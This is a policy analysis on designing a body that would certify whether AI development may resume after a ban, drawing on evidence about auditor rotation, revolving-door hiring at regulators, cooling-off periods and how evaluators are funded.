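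*Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (2017), published by the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael, warned that constant turnover and tight budgets made it hard for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to keep up with fast-changing chemistry. Member states have responded with exceptions to the tenure limit. Since at least 2014, they have let the agency rehire former inspectors, now for up to three years and only when no other qualified candidate is available. Rehired inspectors may fill no more than 20% of inspector posts. OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the tenure limit might hamper the agency's work and allowed one-year extensions, up to three years in total, for at most ten posts. OPCW (2025) then let former staff return once for another seven years, normally after a three-year break, in at most 20 posts.

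The rehiring plan took longer to agree because some states feared it would disadvantage regions that already had few people on the staff. Algeria answered that the agency could use the plan to bring back qualified people from those regions (Abdelhak, 2024, *Statement of H.E. Ambassador Salima Abdelhak*).

None of these documents measures whether inspections got worse, and many come from diplomats who were arguing for more flexibility. Still, states that value the seven-year limit have loosened it repeatedly, which is fair evidence that it was too short for some jobs. The inspectors' rules seem to work better with the exception than without it. Gordon (2024), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Susannah Gordon*, reported that member states agreed the combination of limit and rehiring was working well.

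The OPCW limits how long its inspectors can serve, while its member states cast the votes. A certifying body could instead set a firm term limit for voting members and let technical staff serve longer. New members would then depend heavily on the staff, who could grow used to the companies' own tests over the years. The staff would therefore need to rotate between the companies they assess.

### What happened when auditors rotated

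Financial auditing provides most of the evidence on rotation. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress tightened the rules on the partners who lead and review a listed company's audit. These partners must now leave the client after five consecutive years and stay away for five more, although their firm can keep the client. Lawmakers wanted to end overly close relationships between partners and clients and bring a new perspective to each audit.

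Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, tested the rule with confidential data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data included 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62% of them mandatory. The researchers looked at corrected accounts, inspectors' findings and several other signs of a poor audit. On average, they found no evidence that audit quality fell as partners approached the limit, and little evidence that it rose when new partners arrived. Companies did announce more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change, possibly because new partners were catching old errors.

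This null result is fairly strong. One test could have detected a yearly drift in accruals (accounting adjustments that managers can use to flatter profits) as small as 0.07% of a company's assets, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets. But the rule stopped partners from serving for ten or fifteen years, so the study could not test what would happen without it. Five years may be short enough to prevent the harm. Two of the three researchers held posts at the audit board, which supplied the data but did not review their results.

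After a rotation, new partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year and charged less. As the partner settled in, hours fell and charges rose. For large clients, firms seem to have had the next partner shadow the old one before the handover, so the extra work came earlier.

*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, by Kuang, Li and colleagues, also found no material improvement. Its only statistically significant evidence, which the paper calls somewhat limited, was that accounts were more likely to contain a serious error after a mandatory change, particularly if the audit firm was also fairly new to the client. However, *Mandatory audit partner rotation and earnings informativeness in the bond market* found that bond investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings in the years after a mandatory change. That suggests they trusted the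 figures more, which is of some value to a certifying body, but it does not show that the figures were more accurate.

The European Union goes further and requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change the whole audit firm, normally after ten years. National governments may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The outgoing firm must give its successor a handover file. In the Netherlands, where many companies switched early, first-year audits were more likely to contain errors, yet auditors and other people with a stake in the rule broadly supported it. The EU also hoped the rule would reduce the largest audit firms' dominance, but *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* estimates that it had little or no such effect.

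Gipper and colleagues' US data also suggest that replacing a firm causes more disruption than replacing a partner. In the first year after a switch, regulators were more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. But companies in trouble may be more likely to switch, so the switch may not have caused all the problems. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, reviewed 128 studies and found the evidence fragmented and tied to particular countries.

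Time limits may also matter less than what happens after a bad audit. Gipper, Hail and Leuz found in *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations* that partners who left a client before their five years were up, for reasons other than ordinary ones such as retirement, had often presided over serious failures. Audit firms apparently move people whose work is poor. A certifying body could likewise reassign a member from one company's file to another's, as long as the member kept their vote, because otherwise reassignment would become a way to punish dissent.

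The audit studies give modest support to rotating a certifying body's members one at a time. Two members could examine each company's safety methods. Every two or three years, one of them would switch to examining another company, after working alongside their replacement for a few months. The expected benefit is small, but so are the drawbacks, and the rule would also reassure people who worry about cosy relationships between members and companies.

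### A decision that may come once in a decade

Unlike an auditor, who signs accounts every year, a member of the certifying body might never vote on ending the ban. If applications arrive at random, once every ten years on average, a member with a five-year term has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. A nine-year term raises the chance to 59%.

Nine-year terms would leave the board out of date, though. With one seat changing each year, the average member would have joined four and a half years before the application arrived. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same level of AI ability would have taken about 140 times as much computing power then. A ban would slow this progress, but research on permitted systems would continue, and so might secret projects.

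Members could keep their knowledge current by working through a practice application each year, with real test results and a written verdict. They could also keep a part-time research post, but someone would have to check who paid for the research. Very short terms, such as the two years experts serve on the EU's AI panel, keep knowledge fresher but leave members with less experience. If a board on two-year terms refused an application, most of its members might have left before the company came back with better evidence.

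### A standing board or a panel drawn by lot

The body could instead keep a pool of screened experts and draw a panel from it only when an application arrives. The US nuclear regulator does something similar for disputed licences, keeping a group of lawyers and scientists from which the group's chief judge picks three to hear each case. The commissioners can review the panel's decision. A certifying body would draw names by lot within each speciality, so that nobody could choose the panel to suit the case.

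A drawn panel would know current methods better than a standing board, because its members would have been doing research until the week of the draw. But they would be new to the procedure, the company's evidence and one another, like an audit firm in its first year with a client. A standing board would remember which tests had missed a problem last time. For a drawn panel, permanent staff and a handover file from the previous panel would replace some of that memory, and several months of preparation before the hearings would help make up for the rest.

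Choosing members by lot makes lobbying in advance less rewarding. In the earlier example, one member's vote was worth $5 billion to a company. If the body drew 13 members from a pool of 130, each person would have a one-in-ten chance of a seat, so befriending one of them would be worth $500 million on average. That is still an enormous sum, and the ethics office would have ten times as many people to watch. Everyone in the pool would also have to avoid disqualifying ties for years for a small chance of serving, so the body would probably have to pay them a retainer. If only 39 people qualified, each would have a one-in-three chance of a seat, and much of the protection would disappear.

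A government can also exploit a standing board by waiting until enough members favour resumption. Suppose resumption needs five of nine votes, and three members already favour it when a new government takes office. Staggered terms keep the government from choosing a majority itself, but it needs only two more votes. If the three supporters stay and it replaces one opponent a year with a supporter, it has five votes after its second appointment. It could then encourage a company to apply at once. A law could prevent this by fixing the years in which the board considers applications, although a safe technology might then have to wait for the next date.

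If a panel is drawn by lot for each application, nobody knows who will vote on the application when it is filed. But a government or company can keep applying until it draws a friendly panel. In the earlier lottery, a group that made up 30% of the pool had a 6% chance of a majority. With a fresh draw every year for ten years, its chance of winning at least one majority is nearly half. Requiring nine votes of 13 would cut that ten-year chance to about 4%. The law could also send repeat applications back to the same panel for two or three years, and count a withdrawn application as a refusal so that applicants couldn't avoid a refusal by withdrawing after seeing the names.

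The pool would also need protection, since a government could fill it with sympathetic experts and then invite an application. Only people who joined the pool at least a year before the draw should be eligible, and admissions should follow the same staggered schedule as seats on a board.

If the body's only job is the exit decision, a drawn panel looks better, because lobbying and timing are harder to fix than inexperience. A body that also monitors companies all year needs a standing board. The law could have a small standing board run the tests and keep the records while a drawn panel votes. The board would then control most of what the panel saw, so the panel would need the power to order its own tests and call its own witnesses.

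## Should members be barred from moving to or from AI companies and safety organisations?

Members who can't be reappointed will need work when their term ends, and the employers keenest to hire them may be the AI companies and safety organisations that had a stake in their votes. Studies of other regulators suggest that officials favour particular firms that might hire them, though usually by a modest amount, and that some officials who later work for the other side are stricter than their colleagues. A cooling-off period of about two years seems justified for voting members, and it should cover campaign groups as well as companies. It would reduce the temptation to favour a future employer but not remove it. There is less evidence for a long ban on people arriving from industry.

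### Two theories about the next job

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between regulators and the organisations they regulate. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) sets out two theories about officials who expect to leave. Under the rent-seeking theory, officials are lenient with possible employers, or spend their time building contacts they can sell later. Under the human capital theory, employers want people who know the rules and can handle difficult cases, so officials show their skill by being strict.

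The human capital theory, in which strict regulators improve their job prospects by creating demand for their expertise, does not fit a decision about lifting a ban well. A tough prosecutor creates work for defence lawyers and may become one, but a member who votes to keep the ban leaves AI companies with less work to offer anyone. Strictness would help a member's job prospects only if development resumed, when a member known for demanding safety tests could help companies pass them. A member who hopes to work for a developer therefore has a reason to vote for resuming development even if no company has promised anything.

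A member who used to be an engineer at an AI company may sympathise with old colleagues, but may also know where a company would hide a weakness.

### Patents, credit ratings and fraud cases

The best evidence for rent-seeking comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Many examiners later join such firms, and those who did had granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms. The average grant rate was 63%. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical speciality, so the examiners could not simply have picked those firms' easiest cases.

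An examiner might favour a firm out of admiration, not hope of a reward, and later join it for the same reason. To test for this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that had never hired the examiner but shared a postcode with the one that did. Examiners favoured those firms too, by about 5 percentage points in the comparison with the most controls. The bias towards future employers was also stronger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

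The favoured patents were probably worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. The favouritism did not require an explicit deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results alone do not justify cooling-off periods, which could deter talented people from taking the job.

Credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies, before and after a bias should appear. It found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but found no sign that they inflated anyone else's. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which is modest.

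Elisabeth Kempf's study of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings found support for both theories (summarised in *The Job Rating Game*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). Analysts who later joined investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues overall. But according to ProMarket, their ratings of the future employer's securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the last year of a member's term is the riskiest, and with a single fixed term everyone knows in advance when that year will be.

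The study by deHaan and colleagues most strongly supports the human capital theory. It followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, who worked on 284 accounting cases from 1990 to 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. An increase from the middle of the study's specialisation scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

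However, some outcomes were weaker when such lawyers worked in Washington, where they were close to senior officials, or went to firms with many former SEC staff. The available data also did not include cases that the SEC had investigated and dropped, where leniency would be easiest to hide.

The results may differ because the officials had different opportunities to favour firms. A patent examiner can do so quietly, while an SEC trial lawyer faces an opponent in open court after the commission has filed charges. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that the revolving door can look more desirable in research on one agency than in research on another. A certifying body's vote would be public, like a trial, but its members could hide a favour in the months before it, for instance by agreeing to drop an awkward test.

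### Jobs and payments after a drug's approval

In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad published a study of the careers of 55 FDA staff who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 had left the agency, and 15 of those went on to work or consult for the drug industry. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not trace everyone's later jobs.

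The count measures how common the moves are, but Bien and Prasad did not test whether the 15 had been more lenient than the others. They also could not look at rejected drugs, because the FDA keeps those documents secret. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the agency, replied that so many people check each decision that one reviewer could hardly do anything improper without someone noticing.

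Most members of advisory committees keep their existing jobs and rarely need a new one, but companies can reward them without hiring them. An investigation by the magazine Science (2018) examined payment records from 2013 to 2016 for 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. It found that 40 of them later received more than $10,000 in personal payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or their competitors. Twenty-six of those 40 received more than $100,000, and seven more than $1 million.

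One of the doctors, the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin, sat on a committee that voted 7 to 1 in 2010 for Brilinta, AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug. AstraZeneca later declared nearly $2 million of research payments linked to him. Halperin said the money went to Duke University for a large study of the drug and had not influenced the vote, but he agreed that the prospect of future rewards can bias people.

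The investigation doesn't show that anyone sold a vote. Companies pay prominent specialists whether or not they have sat on a committee, and some of the money came from competitors that the approval may have hurt. All 28 drugs won approval, so there was no comparison with advisers who had helped to block one. The investigation does show a gap in the rules, because the FDA told the magazine that members must disclose any prospective employer but not payments they anticipate. Some medical organisations go further and ask doctors who write treatment guidelines to avoid ties to affected companies for a period afterwards.

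A certifying body would need a similar rule, because many of its members would probably be professors. A developer could give a professor's laboratory $5 million of computing time without hiring the professor. The cooling-off period should therefore cover consulting fees, shares, grants and free computing time as well as salaries. For grants to a whole university, disclosure is probably enough if the former member does not work on the funded project.

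### People who come from industry

There is less evidence against recruits from industry. In a smaller dataset, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, regard the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive and focus instead on a risk of capture among the agency's senior officials. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes this as a risk of cultural bias, because people who have spent decades in one profession may share its assumptions even if they want nothing from it.

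A long ban would do little about such assumptions, which would persist after two years at a university, and it would deprive the body of recent technical knowledge. It would be better to require one year away, deal separately with any shares kept from the old job, and permanently bar members from judging systems or safety methods they helped to build. The year gives a new member time to finish old projects and makes it harder for a company to use membership as an informal secondment.

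### What the law already forbids

US law mostly restricts former officials' contact with the government and leaves them free to take new jobs. The strictest rule in section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code permanently bars former officials, even temporary experts, from contacting the government on someone else's behalf, with intent to influence it, about a specific case in which they personally and substantially took part (Code of Federal Regulations, *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*). Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year. For "very senior" officials, the ban lasts two years and also covers lobbying high-ranking officials throughout the executive branch (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

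The Department of the Interior tells departing staff that the permanent post-employment ban does not cover general rulemaking, so it would probably not apply to a decision to let AI development resume. A member could vote in March to lift the halt for everyone, join a developer in April and help it prepare a licence application. If the member's post counted as senior, they could not contact the body for a year, but their colleagues at the company could.

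When two FDA officials who had worked on approvals of Covid-19 vaccines left for Moderna, a vaccine maker, the FDA's ethics staff told them they could still work with the agency "behind the scenes", according to Fierce Pharma's *Departing FDA staffers told they can still influence the agency*. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* (2024) quotes the FDA's reply that such work does not necessarily amount to lobbying. Even if that is correct, a ban on contact that allows such work leaves most of a former official's value to a company intact.

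Contact bans still have some use. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that when SEC staff sent companies letters questioning their financial filings, those that involved former SEC lawyers in the reply had about 32% lower odds of having to amend the filing. Lawyers who had left recently accounted for the result, which suggests that the advantage comes from knowing people still at the agency and fades as those contacts leave. Some of the difference may instead arise because better lawyers attract clients with better filings.

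The rules on looking for a job while in office are weaker for general matters too. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an official who has written to a bank offering to work as a consultant may keep working on a general rule affecting the bank until the bank shows some interest. But a workplace safety inspector who has sent an unsolicited CV to a textile company must stop inspecting that company at once. If an exit decision counted as a general matter, a member could write to every leading developer the week before the vote and still take part, as long as none had sent an encouraging reply. A founding law should apply the inspector's rule, so that members must withdraw as soon as they approach a developer about a job.

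The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 discourages auditors from moving to senior jobs at the companies they audit, without banning the move. An audit firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officials worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. A company that hires one of its auditors into such a job too soon has to find another audit firm, which gives it a strong reason to wait.

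### How California dropped its cooling-off period

California's AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems to check compliance with state law. The early text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described this as a way to prevent possible collusion. The early text also barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

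Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, but the enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), no longer contains the 12-month bar on later jobs. An individual may not seek, negotiate for or accept employment with the audited company "while participating in the audit", but can apply for a job there as soon as they finish. A broader clause forbids audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. It might cover a secret understanding about a job, but someone would have to prove the understanding existed.

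The restriction on past jobs survived in a narrower form. An audit firm may not assign someone who worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months if they had a material role in what the audit examines. This would exclude an engineer who had recently run the company's safety tests, but not a former member of its sales team. Licensed accountants are exempt from these rules if they follow their profession's standards. The ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029.

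The final law thus restricts recent arrivals more than departures, although the studies of job moves give more reason to worry about departures. The state agency that keeps the register may adopt further independence standards, so it could try to restore the cooling-off period. This would be legally difficult because California does not enforce most contracts that stop people from working where they like, and the enacted clause no longer expressly overrides that law, as the early text did. Since many leading AI companies are in California, a certifying body should have its cooling-off period written into its founding statute rather than rely on promises in its members' contracts.

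### Should the bar cover safety organisations?

The case for exempting safety organisations from the bar is that they pay much less than AI companies. Suppose a former member could earn $200,000 a year at a university, $300,000 at a safety organisation or $1 million at an AI company. Over ten years, the member would earn $1 million more at the safety organisation than at the university, and $8 million more at the company than at the university.

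But smaller rewards can still affect decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that patent examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while those who leave can expect $100,000 or more, with starting salaries of up to about $160,000 for those with a law degree. The examiners favoured possible employers for a gain of tens of thousands of dollars a year. A member who cares about AI risk might also value a post as director of a respected institute far above its salary, and might doubt that the institute would hire someone who had voted to end the ban.

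A bar that covered only companies would make this worse. For two years after a member left, safety organisations would be the only employers with a stake in the decision that could hire them, so a member worried about future income would have more reason to please those organisations. If a member voted to keep the ban and then joined a group that had campaigned for it, the losing side could also cite the move as evidence of bias. Moves like these already cause suspicion in both directions, as the dispute over METR showed.

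A rule that treated AI companies and safety organisations equally would probably restrict moves to companies far more often. Platt (2021) describes a "non-revolving door" between the SEC's enforcement staff and lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. Both groups pursue corporate wrongdoing, but ProMarket reports that none of the enforcement lawyers Platt identified at the SEC in 2015 had left for traditional work of that kind. If members of a certifying body behaved similarly, extending the bar to safety organisations would restrict few moves, and its main benefit would be to make the rule fair.

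The bar could follow the rule suggested earlier for current salaries and cover only organisations that develop general AI or campaign for or against the ban. A safety non-profit that only publishes technical research could then hire former members. Outside evaluators are harder to classify, since they may gain from resumption. Former members should at least not work for any evaluator whose findings they had to judge.

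### The price of two years

AI companies seldom publish what they pay researchers, and pay varies widely. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The table uses round figures and assumes that a former member spends the two years at a university on a salary of $200,000.

| Job the member would otherwise take | Annual pay | Cost of a two-year bar |
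|---|---|---|
| University professor | $200,000 | $0 |
| Researcher at a campaigning safety organisation | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| One of the most sought-after researchers | $10 million | $19.6 million |

The body could pay members to wait before taking such jobs. Former members of the European Commission can draw 40% to 65% of their old basic salary for up to two years, during which the Commission also reviews their new jobs. On a salary of $200,000, half pay for two years would total $200,000, an eighth of the senior researcher's $1.6 million loss. Covering a loss of that size for each of 13 members would cost $20.8 million. That is about twice the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre, but about 0.4% of the $5 billion that one vote was worth to a company in the earlier example.

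The payment should be the same for everyone. If it matched what each member could have earned elsewhere, the body would have to rely on members' own accounts of their job offers, and a friendly company could raise a member's payment by making a generous offer it never expected to honour. But a flat payment would overpay a professor and be far too little for a researcher earning $10 million.

Compensating members would help with recruitment more than it would reduce temptation. If the senior researcher has ten working years left, a two-year bar cuts the $8 million advantage of a company job by only a fifth, to $6.4 million. Compensation doesn't reduce that advantage further, because members receive the compensation however they vote and can still collect the $6.4 million afterwards.

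The delay reduces the expected gain mainly by making the job less certain. A company that promised the job in writing would risk a bribery charge, and in two years its managers may leave or the member's skills may become outdated. If the chance of getting the job fell from 80% to 40%, the expected gain would fall by 60%, from $6.4 million to about $2.6 million. A five-year bar would cut it further, but it would also cost the researcher $4 million, which few mid-career people would accept.

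### Catching people who break the rule

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. A job offer can work as a reward without one, because officials can see what happened to their predecessors, so there may be no message for an investigator to find. Barring the job avoids this difficulty, since the ethics office only has to find out where a former member works, not prove why they were hired.

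Former members could get around a bar by advising a developer through a consultancy, or by starting a company that the developer buys two years later. The law could require them to report all their income and clients each year until the bar ends. It could also follow Sarbanes-Oxley in placing some of the burden on companies, by disqualifying any developer that paid a former member before the bar ended from applying for a licence. This would also work against a foreign company that national courts could not easily fine, as long as it wanted a licence. It would have less effect on a company that needed no further permission once the ban on AI development had ended, so the law should keep financial penalties as well.

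### Staff and recruitment

The patent examiners, credit analysts and SEC lawyers in these studies were mostly ordinary staff rather than agency heads. A certifying body's engineers would choose which tests to run and write the reports that members read, so a rule for members alone would not cover many of the people best placed to do a company a favour. Young staff also have more of their careers ahead of them, so the prospect of a job at a company may influence them more.

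Applying the same bar to technical staff would be expensive, though. Suppose the body has 100 technical staff and 15 leave each year. If each could earn $500,000 a year at an AI company but only $150,000 elsewhere, compensating them for two years would cost $10.5 million for each year's leavers. Without compensation, many would not apply in the first place. deHaan and colleagues expect that an agency that closed its revolving door would have to pay more or would find it harder to attract the best lawyers.

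A narrower rule seems sensible for staff, who could wait six months to a year before joining a company whose systems they had tested. Managers could take them off a company's file as soon as they began looking for work there. Senior staff who advised members on the final vote should follow the members' rule, because they could have as much influence as the members.

Even if members were paid while barred, the bar would change who applies. A professor close to retirement would lose almost nothing by accepting it, but a 32-year-old engineer might return to find that the field had changed. The body could end up with older members who know less about current methods. The bar would also deter some people who think development can safely resume, as would a rule that makes members sell their shares.

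The two-year bar would be easier to accept if panels were drawn by lot and the bar applied only to people who had served on one. With the earlier pool of 130 experts for 13 seats, a senior researcher's expected loss would fall from $1.6 million to $160,000. If the bar applied to everyone in the pool, each would lose the full amount, and most would probably decline to join.

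## Who should pay for the body and for the tests it relies on?

Rules about members' shares and later jobs leave open who funds the certifying body and who pays the outside evaluators whose tests its members would read. The best evidence, from a field experiment on pollution audits in India, suggests that evaluators report far more honestly when the companies they test neither choose nor pay them and someone else checks their work. The AI laws and agreements of 2026 mostly let AI companies both choose and pay their evaluators. For the body itself, the main danger is a budget that grows or shrinks depending on whether its members certify that AI development may resume.

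### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

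Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories. They picked about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
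2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

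Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the factories exceeded the limit. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that would attract no attention, since 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

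The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. This improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest firms, since audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the factories under the new ones. Some cheating continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' smoke readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

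About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than in the comparison group. This figure is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories cut their pollution most. Similarly, honest tests would probably lead AI companies to improve their safety methods only if failing a test had consequences for them.

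### Which parts of the package mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The researchers had too few factories to test each one separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories would keep choosing lenient ones. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent the readings.

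There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. When accuracy pay began, a year after the rest, reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. That suggests accuracy pay made auditors more honest, provided nothing else changed for those factories at the same time. Late in the experiment, the engineers also re-checked some factories that were under the old rules, and auditors whose work there had recently been re-checked became more accurate. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

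The higher fee alone was probably not enough to make auditors work honestly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. An average auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have earned more by taking the fee and faking the results, so the re-checks or the fear of losing future work must have had some effect.

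A certifying body could copy all four parts, but some would need changes. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year. Only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI systems, so a company that could not choose its evaluator could still try to befriend all of them. Re-checking one test in five is also too little when a decision depends on few tests. An evaluator who faked ten results would have an 11% chance of escaping every re-check (0.8¹⁰), but the chance rises to 51% for one who faked only three. A second team should therefore repeat every test that could decide the vote.

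Paying for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer to AI. An engineer can measure smoke again and get close to the true level, but nobody can reliably measure the chance that an AI system will escape human control. If two teams use the same flawed method, a bonus for agreement rewards their shared mistake. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The body could plant a flaw in some copies of an AI system and pay more to evaluators who found it. It would also need to include copies without a planted flaw and penalize false alarms, or evaluators would profit from calling every copy dangerous.

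The experiment also leaves open who should fund the central pool. The researchers raised the money themselves, so they tested what happens when factories stop paying their own auditors without testing a levy to replace those payments. Companies that pay a levy have a reason to lobby over its size and who controls it.

### Taxes, fees and levies

Other regulators get their money in several ways, which the table compares by whether the payer can choose the examiner and whether the examiner earns more by giving a particular answer.

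| Model | Who pays | Can the payer choose the examiner? | Does approval bring in more money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxes | The public | No | No |
| US drug fees | Drug companies | No | No, because the fees share out a total set in advance |
| US nuclear fees | Applicants and reactor operators | No | No, because the fees share out a set budget |
| US audit-board levy | Listed companies and brokers | No | No |
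| Credit ratings before 2008 | The company selling the security | Yes | Yes, through repeat business |

Funding the body through taxes keeps it from relying on companies' money but leaves it dependent on politicians, who can cut its budget after an unwelcome finding or never give it enough. The US government's AI testing centre, for example, gets only $10 million a year.

Drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's reviewing since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues see this as a good precedent for AI because the companies that want to sell the product bear the cost, while a public agency keeps the decision. A company owes the application fee, more than $4 million for most new drugs, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Each year the agency calculates how much the fees should raise and sets the rates so that about 80% comes from yearly charges on approved drugs. Approving another drug therefore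 lowers the charge on each drug without changing the total. But if a certifying body with only one decision to make copied this design, nobody would owe the yearly charges until it voted to let development resume, so most of its income would depend on a yes vote.

The drug fees also give the industry a say in how the FDA works. The law authorising them expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates targets with the companies, including review deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even so, a certifying body should not have to bargain with AI companies over deadlines to keep its funding.

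The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the industry. It bills applicants roughly $300 for each hour its staff spend on a review, whatever the result, and collects most of the rest through yearly fees on licensed reactors. Congress sets the budget, so a longer review or a new licence changes how much each company pays but not how much the commission can spend.

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is also funded by a levy that divides up a set budget, but it can charge companies without first approving anything. The board draws up the budget, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves it, and the board divides the bill among listed companies and brokers. Companies that don't pay face legal action. A company's bill doesn't depend on what the board's inspectors find, and the board can't raise its income by being lenient or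 strict. The board still depends on the commission, which could cut the board's budget.

Kalkar and colleagues take this levy as a model for paying AI evaluators, but it funds only the regulator. Listed companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. A similar levy would suit the certifying body's running costs, but the evaluators would need a separate arrangement closer to the one in Gujarat.

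Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues recount that securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings and then collapsed with the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

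Brundage and colleagues think insurers could pay AI auditors instead, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. That could work for ordinary accidents, but it would work badly for deciding whether AI development may resume, because an insurer has little reason to price a catastrophe that would bankrupt it no matter how carefully it had tested.

### Who pays AI evaluators now?

Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators currently rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. In January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year towards other ways of funding evaluators. Under the laws and agreements that followed, AI companies mostly still hire and pay their evaluators.

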